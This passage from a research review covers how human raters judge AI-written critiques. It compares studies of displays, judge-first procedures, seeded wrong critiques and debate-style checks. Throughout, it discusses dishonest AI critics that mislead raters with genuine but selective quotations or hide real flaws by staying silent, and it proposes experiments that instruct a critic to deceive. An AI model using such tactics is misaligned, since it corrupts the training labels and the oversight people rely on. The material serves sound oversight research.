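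How far the story experiments apply to other tasks depends mainly on what the rater can see. Judges could not open the story, so evidence could be hidden from them, and this was the leading cause of error. A rater checking a ten-line program can see all the evidence, but one checking a summary of a 200-page report has no time to read it all. Suppose the summary correctly states that sales rose over the year, and the critic quotes a genuine sentence saying they fell in the first half. The rater can confirm the quotation in seconds and still be misled by it, unless they also find the full-year figure.

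These experiments tested active arguments, so they reveal little about a critic that detects a flaw but doesn't mention it. Saying nothing might be safer for a deceptive critic, because it leaves no false statement for anyone to check.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave trained raters dishonest critiques of sound answers along with the sources needed to check them. Experiment 3 used deliberate deception against correct beliefs, but the participants were students who could not look anything up. The freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues could search online, but the model's errors were not deliberate. Dong and colleagues showed falsified scores to experts, but only after the experts had recorded their own.

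To fill the gap, researchers would need a set of answers that experts had confirmed as sound. Trained raters would then score each answer, with their usual tools and documents, under one of these conditions:

- no critique
- a critique from the ordinary critic, including any honest false alarms
- a critique from the same critic, instructed to get the answer marked down

The difference between the last condition and the first would show how much damage a dishonest critic does. Comparing the dishonest critiques with honest false alarms would show how much of that damage comes from deliberate deception. The researchers should generate several dishonest critiques for each answer and use the most persuasive, as Khan and colleagues did, because unconvincing critiques could understate the damage. They could also test whether a critic can hide real flaws, by giving it flawed answers and instructing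 it to defend them or keep quiet.

Dishonest critiques should be rare, since raters who saw one on every other answer would soon become suspicious. The experiment therefore has to be large, but it is still feasible. If raters working alone mark down 10% of sound answers, detecting a rise to 20% takes about 200 ratings in each condition. Forty raters who each scored 100 answers, including five with dishonest critiques, would supply that many for the dishonest condition. In practice, the experiment should collect more than 200, because ratings by the same person are not independent.

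Raters should also record which sources they opened and whether they think each critique they rejected was a mistake or an attempt to mislead. Half of them could learn the correct answers as they work, to test whether feedback helps professionals as much as it helped students. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell the raters about the deception and keep the affected labels out of training.

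Access to sources might let raters dismiss nearly all the false complaints, which would mean the story experiments overstate the danger for work where raters can check the evidence. But if research strengthened raters' wrong beliefs, as it did for the freelancers, giving them more time and documents would not be enough to keep the labels accurate.

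## Choosing what the rater sees

A fact-checking assistant may search the web, select quotations, reason from them to a verdict and attach a confidence score. The quotations can be sound even if the reasoning is wrong. A rater who sees only the quotations may reach the right label, while one who also sees the verdict may copy the mistake. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the harm from wrong critiques by choosing which parts of the critic's output to display, without improving the critic itself.

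Suppose the policy summarizes a company report and writes that sales rose in 2025, and the critic thinks this is wrong. The developer could show the rater any of the following:

- the verdict that the sentence is inaccurate
- the critic's confidence, such as 70%
- the reasoning that led to the verdict
- the passages from the report that the critic relied on
- everything the critic's search returned, including passages it did not use
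- the best case that the sentence is accurate after all

To hide the critic's verdict, the developer has to show evidence for sound answers as well as flawed ones. If comments appear only when the critic objects, their presence reveals the verdict.

The experiments below tested assistants that judged whether a claim or answer was correct, not critics that list flaws, so the results apply only partly to critiques.

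### Ten ways to show one fact-check

The most detailed comparison is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, working at Google DeepMind, asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already voted on the correct label for each sentence. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, copy useful quotations, reason about each claim and rate the sentence. A program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, which rules out invented quotations but not misleading ones.

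The assistant rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual crowdworkers rated 75.1% correctly on their own. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. Because higher confidence went with higher accuracy, they accepted the assistant's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used a majority vote of the crowdworkers.

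This routing sent 280 sentences to people. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of them and the crowdworkers' vote was right on 71.3%, so the combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested which display helped people most on these 280 sentences. They drew ten groups of about 72 raters from the same pool as before and spread participants from the first experiment evenly across the groups. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows five of the ten conditions.

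| Display | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite ratings | 64.9% | no reliable change | no reliable change |

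The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the assistant's 60.5% accuracy on the sentences. Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no reliable gain overall. Quoted evidence was the only display that helped when the assistant was right without doing harm when it was wrong.

Raters may have ignored the plain search results and the opposing outputs. The opposing outputs had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

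Adding a confidence score didn't protect raters either. When the assistant was wrong, verdicts shown with a score reliably lowered accuracy, while the drop from verdicts alone could have been chance. The scores on these sentences were all 62% or less, so raters followed wrong verdicts even when the stated confidence was low.

"Wrong" here means the assistant's final verdict was wrong. Its quotations may often have been accurate and relevant, which would explain why they did no harm. The experiment doesn't show how raters respond when the quotations themselves mislead, for example because a dishonest critic left out the one that matters.

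Compared with showing evidence alone, showing raters the assistant's verdicts and reasoning raised their accuracy by about 7 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, adding verdicts and reasoning would improve the labels only if the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. But a very accurate assistant might do better alone. If it were right 90% of the time and the same rates held, raters who saw its verdicts and reasoning would be right about 82% of the time.

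### The combined result and the effect of practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 people to collect enough ratings of each sentence for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the assistant's ratings of the other 1,638 sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% for routing with unassisted raters.

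Practice may explain part of this gain. The 264 people came from a pool that included participants in the earlier experiments, but the unassisted votes came from the first wave, when people were newer to the task. In a later wave, the researchers compared assisted and unassisted raters after both groups had a chance to practice. Unassisted individuals got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3%. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with evidence, so evidence no longer made a reliable difference.

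The fullest display, with verdicts, reasoning and confidence, now lowered overall individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. One likely reason is that better raters lose more accuracy by copying the assistant, which was right on 60.5% of these sentences. A rater who would otherwise have been right on 67.3% of the copied sentences loses about 7 points of accuracy on them, while one who would have been right on 74.1% loses about 14.

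With routing, the assistant was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, and the assisted vote was wrong on about 43 of its 280. About three-quarters of the errors in the 91.3% result were therefore confident mistakes by the assistant that no rater had a chance to correct. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. A developer who uses routing should still have people check a random sample of the confident cases.

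### Showing the case for both sides

Two years earlier, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had tested whether an argument for the other side protects people from a wrong explanation. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations after reading passages from Wikipedia, and it was right about 78% of the claims.

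| Display | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| One-sided explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments that the claim is true and that it is false | 73% | 56% |

When a one-sided explanation was wrong, people judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% when they saw the claim alone. Two-sided arguments raised accuracy on these claims to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the one-sided explanation was right. At those rates, two-sided arguments would give more correct labels only if the assistant was wrong more than 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong 22% of the time, so people were more accurate overall with one-sided explanations.

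That average doesn't show a problem for training, which is that a majority vote can't remove errors that raters copy from the same assistant. A developer might reasonably accept a slightly lower average if it made the raters' errors less correlated with the critic's.

People mainly compared how convincing the two arguments were, which works only if the truth is easier to argue for. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. GPT-3.5's argument for the claim repeated the wrong ranking as fact, while its argument against gave the correct ranking, fifth. A reader who didn't know the answer had no way to choose between these two confident statements. In other cases, the model failed to argue for the wrong side and both arguments gave the same answer, which was a useful clue. A stronger model might not make this mistake.

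Combining the explanation with the passages did not solve the problem. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw both scored 43%, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that showing raters evidence alone works better than adding it to a verdict. People spent about 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1 minute with the explanation alone, so a developer with a fixed budget would get fewer labels by showing passages.

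Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check a model's answers themselves. The participants were 125 high-school graduates, who saw problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. A one-sided explanation raised these figures to 74% and 58%. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones.

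Each of these percentages is based on about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance. But the pattern agrees with the earlier results, including the first study by Recchia and colleagues, where people who read an argument for each option did better on questions the model got wrong. Participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, in 83% of cases, even though it led them to accept the most wrong answers.

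A single argument can also sway people on subjects they know. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 answers to common-sense questions. Arguments for an answer, against it or on both sides all shifted the ratings. An argument against an answer is close to a critique, so raters may need protection from one-sided critiques even on everyday questions.

### Sources and visible contradictions

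Links to sources are an easier way to provide evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions that most people get wrong, each with a right or wrong answer from a model. Explanations made people agree more with both right answers (78%, up from 67%) and wrong ones (83%, up from 78%). Three source links raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. When people saw both links and an explanation, they agreed with 80% of right answers and 77% of wrong ones, so the explanation removed most of the links' protection against wrong answers.

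Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Those who opened one were right more often when the model was wrong (37% versus 24%), though they may have been more careful to begin with. Some participants said that links made an answer seem more credible, which would be a problem if a critic attached real but irrelevant sources to a false complaint.

People read evidence much more often when it is already in front of them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people judge a fact-checking system's verdicts. The two evidence documents for each claim were in the same window and opened with a click. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Written explanations reduced the share who opened everything from 83% to about 56%.

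The explanations, which pointed to specific passages in the documents, did not reliably make participants more likely to accept wrong verdicts. This is encouraging, but participants who didn't accept a verdict only had to choose to "do more research", which is easier than declaring it wrong, while raters often have to commit to a score. Every participant also had access to the evidence, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the evidence protected them.

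The same experiment gives another reason not to display confidence. The researchers chose the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be correct than low-certainty ones. Participants still accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 47% of the low-certainty ones. A confidence score therefore influences raters even when it is uninformative, and a developer who hasn't checked it against known answers should not show it.

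Wrong explanations sometimes contain contradictions that can help people notice the error. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the other wrong ones. The contradictions arose naturally on three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap. Si and colleagues found that contradictions were the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation.

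A developer could automatically check critiques for contradictions and highlight them. But most people in Kim and colleagues' study accepted a wrong answer even though its explanation contradicted it within a single paragraph. Contradictions will also become a rarer cue if newer critics are more consistent.

### A task where explanations worked best

The results so far favor evidence over reasoning, but *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Eighty university students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions on which the model was right exactly six times out of ten. "Recovery" is the share of the model's wrong answers that participants rejected in favor of the correct one.

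| Display with the model's answer | Accuracy | Agreement when the model was right | Recovery when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The model's explanations helped people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Only the group that saw explanations was more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time. Even so, this group failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes. The gain in accuracy is large, but the correction rate is based on only 80 answers per group. The study also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether people with explanations corrected the model's mistakes more often than they would have found the right answers alone.

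Cohen and colleagues got a very different result on visual puzzles, in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. Recovery was lowest, at 16.2%, when people saw explanations written by a model, compared with 37.5% when they saw probabilities. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and no display improved accuracy more than showing the answer alone. In a separate study of 27 people, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy on these puzzles from 37% to 50%. Seeing an explanation afterwards barely changed accuracy, at 49%, but made people more confident.

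### Why the results disagree

The assistant's accuracy can't explain the whole conflict. The model was right on 60% of both the LSAT questions and the visual puzzles, and Google DeepMind's assistant was right on 60.5% of its hard sentences, but explanations greatly improved raters' accuracy only on the LSAT questions. The assistant's accuracy still affects whether a display helps on average, because it determines how often raters see a correct verdict.

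A better explanation is whether the rater can check the reasoning against what is on the page. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that this is hard in most tasks. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the passage and notice where the argument fails. An explanation of why a sentence about medicine is accurate depends on facts that aren't on the page, so it may read just as well when those facts are false.

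Giving people all the information is not enough if using it takes too much effort. The visual puzzles were complete too, but people had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes over-reliance as partly a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. In its experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do alone, while explanations that were harder to understand increased it. This fits both results from Cohen and colleagues, but the two tasks in that study also used different models and explanations, so the format may not explain the difference between the results. The expert explanations also complicate this account, since they concerned the same LSAT questions but helped much less.

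Paying people a bonus for accuracy has had mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a bonus reduced over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate, and raters still over-relied on verdicts with reasoning. The bonus did raise the accuracy of raters working without the assistant from 61% to 67% on the sentences the assistant got wrong, so people could do better on those sentences by trying harder.

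The rater's skill also matters. The entrance-exam problems were also complete on the page, but most participants could not follow them well enough to find an error. Palod and colleagues found that arguments for and against an answer helped most when people thought they might solve the problem given more time. Their accuracy was 64% with both arguments and 47% with the answer alone. People who said they already knew the answer did worse with both arguments (62%) than with only the model's answer (80%), though few cases were in this group. Together with the later wave at Google DeepMind, this suggests that a display can help a novice and distract someone who no longer needs it.

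All of these hypotheses come from comparing different studies. To test them properly, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by giving raters the same explanations of the same answers with and without the source documents.

### A display for each kind of task

The evidence supports different displays for different tasks, with more confidence in the first two rows of this table than in the others.

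| Task | Show | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts that are not in the answer | Word-for-word quotations in the same window, with the full search results available | Verdict, reasoning and confidence |
| Following a short argument or piece of code | Reasoning tied to particular lines, plus test results for code | Confidence |
| Judging specialist work that the rater can only partly follow | The case for and against the answer, with sources; refer disputed claims to an expert | A one-sided critique |
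| Judging images or layout | The exact place to look, with a very short comment | Long verbal explanations |
| Any task with practiced raters who do well alone | Evidence on request | Verdict and confidence |

The shared-list example belongs in the second row. Suppose the answer contains the correct code, `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`, and the critic wrongly complains that all the inner lists are the same object. The display could include the result of adding 1 to the first of three lists, which is `[[1], [], []]`. A rater can see that the other two lists have not changed and dismiss the complaint. If the code had the bug, the result would be `[[1], [1], [1]]`. The critic may propose the test, but a program should run it so that the critic can't make up the result.

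Confidence scores are more useful to the developer than to the rater. A developer can check them against known answers and use them to decide which items people should judge, as in the Google DeepMind study.

Developers should test a display on their own raters before adopting it, and measure accuracy separately on items the critic got right and items it got wrong. If unassisted raters are right on 60% of the items the critic gets wrong, detecting a drop to 45% takes about 170 ratings of such items for each display. More are needed if each rater judges several items. Developers should repeat the test as raters gain experience, because a display that helped at first may later have no effect or make raters less accurate.

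## Ordering the work so that the critic does not set the verdict

Developers must decide both what raters see and when they see it. If the critique appears together with the answer, a rater may adopt the critic's opinion without forming their own, and no one can tell from the final label whether this happened. Asking for a verdict first makes this harder and records what the rater thought before the critique could influence them.

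The table shows a procedure based on this idea. The times are invented for an example in which the answer takes six minutes to rate without the critique, and the critique makes three claims.

| Step | What the rater does | Error it guards against | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judges the answer alone and records a verdict, a confidence from 0% to 100% and any concerns | Anchoring on the critic's verdict | 6 min |
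| 2 | Opens the critique | Missing a flaw that the critic found | 30 s |
| 3 | Checks each claim against the answer or a source and marks it upheld, rejected or unresolved | Believing a claim because it sounds expert | 3 min |
| 4 | Looks again at the parts the critique does not mention | Examining only what the critic raised | 1 min |
| 5 | Gives a final verdict and confidence, while the software keeps the first ones | Losing a correct first verdict without a trace | 30 s |

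Raters also need to know beforehand that some critiques are wrong, and the wording of the warning matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people either how accurate a medical AI was or how likely it was to be wrong. Emphasizing the risk of error did more to limit the AI's influence. It is therefore better to tell raters that "one critique in ten is wrong" than that "the critic is 90% accurate".

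### Evidence for judging first

In the best-known experiment, from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, meant to make them think harder: deciding before seeing the advice, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking to request it.

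When the advice was wrong, people answered 27% of questions correctly with the forcing designs, compared with 8% when they saw the advice at once. People without any AI answered 49% of the same questions correctly, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Forcing also didn't raise accuracy across all questions (57% against 56%), which implies that people made less use of good advice. Based on these averages, accuracy on questions with correct advice was roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without it. The 27% pools all three designs, which did not differ reliably from one another, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

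Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested that step separately with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's flags together with the image, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the second group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small for a study of 19 people, but they are in the same direction as those in the meal experiment.

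Radiologists who saw the flags from the start also agreed with one another more. A developer who tracked only agreement between raters would have counted this as an improvement, although part of the increase came from radiologists following the same AI, including its mistakes.

A first opinion may offer little protection if it rests on too little information. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading the seller's description, and again after reading each of two other sources, an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves. Half read the summary first and half read the reviews first. Although everyone had already recorded an opinion, whichever of the two sources they read first still anchored their judgment. The AI summary had more influence when it came first, and negative summaries moved people more than positive ones.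 Raters should therefore read the whole answer, and any source it depends on, before they give a first verdict.

Other attempts to make people think harder have failed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices with tactics such as flattery. A brief warning from a second AI reduced how often they followed the chatbot's steering from 72% to 54%. When people had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63%, not reliably different from having no warning. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies. These results are a reason for the developer to test the procedure on its own raters before trusting it.

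Duolingo, a language-learning company, has used the same order in practice. In the project described in *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, for example that the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian, and saw a model's labels only after making their own judgments. The project did not include a comparison with the opposite order, so it shows that the method is workable but not that it produces better labels.

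In a sample weighted toward disagreements with a model, the company's earlier human labels were usually right when they assigned an attribute, but for most attributes they missed many cases, often around half. A second look is worth having because a procedure that never let raters revise their first verdicts would keep omissions like these.

### Checking claim by claim

In step 3, the rater answers several small questions before returning to the large one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some support for this in an experiment using 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and made no reliable difference when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each problem, without seeing the model's answers, showed less sign of copying. But when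 the model was right, they scored 25 points lower than those who saw its answers, and about 8 points lower than people with no help. Splitting up the work can therefore reduce over-reliance, but it can also deprive raters of good advice. Step 3 tries to avoid that loss by having raters check the critic's actual claims, but this experiment did not test that combination.

A claim should not be marked "upheld" just because it contains something true. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose three questions to ask of judgments in scientific peer review, which also suit critiques: whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the claim interprets the work correctly, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision.

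In the earlier example, a critic objects to a correct summary of a year's rising sales by quoting a genuine sentence about a fall in the first half. Its claim passes the first question but fails the second, so the rater should reject it. A complaint about one awkward word might pass both questions and still should barely affect the score.

The form should make it as easy to reject a claim as to uphold it, because people let more errors stand when rejecting takes extra work, as happened in *Bias in the Loop*. Requiring one click per claim also confirms that the rater has at least reached each one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a similar check. Before giving a final decision, people are asked to select the features that the AI's explanation mentioned.

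A better critic may not make this step faster. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a code review that correctly listed every planted problem, and told them that a machine had written it. These developers took as long as those working alone, because they had to interpret each comment and check it in the code.

### How a critique directs attention

Checking every claim in a critique won't reveal a flaw that the critique leaves out, and a detailed critique may make raters less likely to look for one. To try out their proposals, Wang, Spinde and colleagues gave four researchers an AI critique of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The critique listed strengths and weaknesses but included no rating. The researchers rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers, who had each written a separate review, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

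Wang, Spinde and colleagues suggest that the shared list of issues may have anchored everyone's ratings near the borderline, even though the critic had not stated a verdict. This is only a hint, since it comes from four people and one paper, which two of them never opened. The original reviewers had also seen the authors' replies before settling on their ratings.

Code review provides more direct evidence. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers given an automated review kept to the places it mentioned, while those working alone commented on widely varying parts of a program. Several raters who read the same critique may all examine the same places and miss the same flaw elsewhere.

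*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that seems at first to contradict this. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review, without a score, to each of 22,977 papers. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and 55.6% said it had not.

But people are poor judges of such influence. Participants in the product experiment underestimated the effect of the AI summaries. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, developers looked longer at code labeled "LLM-generated", and even those who said they reviewed it no differently tended to give it some extra attention. The AAAI survey results are also a reason to care where a critic directs people. Respondents considered AI reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasize minor issues, and 49% of committee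 members agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

Withholding the AI's verdict can still help. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants chose whether to send police or medical help to people in crisis. When a biased AI flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, participants kept to their own unbiased decisions. But a long critique can take up all the time a rater has, unlike a flag that raises a single issue.

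Steps 1 and 4 are meant to limit this effect by having the rater list concerns before seeing the critique, then return to the parts of the answer it did not cover. A developer can check whether this works by comparing how many real problems assisted and unassisted raters find in those parts of the same answers. If assisted raters find far fewer, they are completing step 4 without searching carefully.

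### Checks around the rater

Raters may take less care over their first verdicts when they expect a critique to catch their mistakes. One remedy is to withhold the critique on a random tenth of items and not tell raters which ones until they have submitted a first verdict. On half of these *unassisted controls*, the software can ask for a second look anyway. This shows how often raters change their minds without a critique, and the developer can subtract that rate from the rate of changes after a critique. The developer can also hold occasional sessions announced in advance as unassisted. If first verdicts are clearly better in those sessions, raters are being careless when they expect help.

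The developer also needs items on which the critique is known to be wrong. Such a *seeded critique* might report a nonexistent flaw in an answer that experts have confirmed as sound, or endorse an answer with a known error. The critic's own past mistakes make better seeds than invented ones because they have its usual style and plausibility. The developer should use few seeded critiques, since adding wrong critiques may itself make raters more suspicious. If 10% of ordinary critiques are wrong and seeded ones make up 5% of what raters see, the overall share of wrong critiques rises to 14.5%. The developer should keep the labels from seeded items out of training.

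Raters should learn how they did on these items soon afterwards, since the students studied by Jones and colleagues learned to discount a bad adviser only when they received the correct answers. Feedback must also cover critiques known to be right, because raters who hear only about critiques they should have rejected could easily learn to reject them all.

A second rater who has not seen the critique should judge every item on which the first rater changed their verdict, plus a random sample of the others. The sample is necessary because a missed flaw often causes no change of verdict. When the two raters disagree, an adjudicator can read both verdicts and reasons without knowing which rater saw the critique, and then examine the disputed claim.

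The adjudicator also needs a rule for unclear cases. At Duolingo, a senior expert audited labels at random, reviewed selected disagreements with the model and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. An adjudicator who applied this rule to raters' first verdicts would need clear evidence to side with the critic against them. The rule suits tasks where false alarms are the main danger, but some flawed answers that the rater first approved would stay approved.

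### Reading one rater's log

For each item, the log should contain both verdicts and confidence levels, the critic's version, the mark on each claim, the sources the rater opened and the time spent on each step. Once experts have established the truth for some items, the developer can separate helpful changes of verdict from harmful ones.

In an invented example, one rater has judged 120 such items as sound or flawed. The critique was right on 80 and wrong on 40. Wrong critiques are more common here than in normal use because the developer planted some.

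| Rater's response | Critique right | Critique wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict already matched the critique | 56, correct | 12, wrong |
| Disagreed and kept the first verdict | 9, wrong | 21, correct |
| Disagreed and adopted the critic's verdict | 15, now correct | 7, now wrong |

The rater's first verdicts were right on 56 + 21 + 7 = 84 items, and the final verdicts on 56 + 15 + 21 = 92. The critiques led the rater to correct 15 errors and make seven new ones. The *deference rate* is the share of disagreements in which the rater adopted the critic's verdict. It was 15 / 24 = 63% when the critic was right and 7 / 28 = 25% when the critic was wrong, so this rater could partly tell good critiques from bad ones.

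A single deference rate would hide this. The rater deferred to the critic in 22 of 52 disagreements. A second rater could also defer 22 times, but to 10 correct critiques and 12 wrong ones. That rater would finish with 82 correct verdicts, two fewer than before seeing any critiques.

If only one critique in ten were wrong, as might happen in ordinary work, the first rater's final accuracy would be 0.9 × 71/80 + 0.1 × 21/40 = 85%, up from 70%. The estimate of harm is rough because, with seven changes in 28 chances, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 43%. A rater who sees two wrong critiques with known answers a day would need four working weeks to produce even these 40 cases.

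The 68 items in the first row show nothing about reliance. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* explains, when a person and an AI agree from the start, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. Changes in confidence may still be informative. If the rater became much surer of the 12 wrong verdicts after reading the critique, those verdicts would probably be harder to correct later.

### Stubborn verdicts, slow work and recognizable tests

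Raters who judge first can become anchored to their own verdict instead of the critic's. The radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's view, and revised in only about 5% of the cases where the two disagreed. This was probably too few, since the AI was more accurate overall. The experts who scored teaching videos for Dong and colleagues were similarly reluctant to revise. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. A rater who has already recorded a verdict might therefore accept a wrong critique that agrees with it and dismiss a correct one that doesn't.

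Fogliato and colleagues also found that when radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had judged before seeing its opinion were less likely to want a colleague's. The software should therefore refer important disagreements to an adjudicator automatically. A correct critique can then still lead to a corrected label even if the rater refuses to revise, so developers shouldn't judge the procedure by how often raters revise.

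The extra time is harder to avoid. At the invented times above, a rater completes about 5.5 items an hour with the full procedure and 10 without a critic. The procedure may take only slightly longer than showing the critique from the start, since raters have to read the answer and check the claims either way. Fogliato and colleagues found that both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied too much to rule out a modest difference.

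A faster version would require steps 3 and 4 only when the first verdict and the critique disagree. In the example log, they disagree on 52 of 120 items, so the average time would fall from 11 minutes to 8.7. However, the 12 items on which the rater and the critic were both wrong would skip those steps, so a random sample of agreements should still get the full check.

Raters may also learn to recognize seeded critiques, particularly if these come from an older policy or concern the same few topics. The developer can draw seeded critiques from recent work and retire each one after giving feedback on it. To check whether raters still recognize them, the developer can compare how often raters reject seeded critiques with how often they reject wrong critiques that experts later find in a random audit of ordinary work. If a rater rejects 90% of the seeded critiques but only 60% of the others,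 and the two sets are equally difficult, the 60% is the better guide to how reliable that rater's labels are. Because raters also improve with practice, the developer should compare results from the same period.

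## Adding a second voice to check the critic

Even with that procedure, a label can depend on whether one rater notices that one critic is wrong. Developers can make this easier by adding another model to challenge or test the critique. Take the correct summary of a year's rising sales, which the critic attacks by quoting a genuine sentence about a fall in the first half. The developer could add one of these:

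- A *defender* answers the critique on behalf of the answer, for example by quoting the full-year figure.
- *Opposed critics* argue separately, one that the summary is flawed and one that it is sound. This is a form of debate.
- A *critic of the critique* reviews only the critique, and might report that the quotation is genuine but covers just six months.
- *Agreeing critics* review the summary without seeing each other's work, and the rater sees a complaint only if all of them make it.

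| Second voice | Against an honest mistake | Against a bias the models share | Against deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Can point to the mistake, unless it gives in | May accept the false complaint | Can supply evidence the critic left out, but may also defend a bad answer |
| Opposed critics | Give the rater a reason to doubt the wrong side | May argue from the same false premise | Make omissions harder, but reward whichever side argues better |
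| Critic of the critique | Can remove claims that fail a check | May approve the mistake | Catches false statements more easily than omissions |
| Agreeing critics | Remove mistakes that only one critic makes | Repeat the mistake with more apparent support | One dishonest critic can't raise a false alarm alone, but can hide a real flaw by staying silent |

These entries are our expectations based on how each arrangement works. Researchers have tested debate much more than the other arrangements, often with models as judges.

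### How much one critique adds

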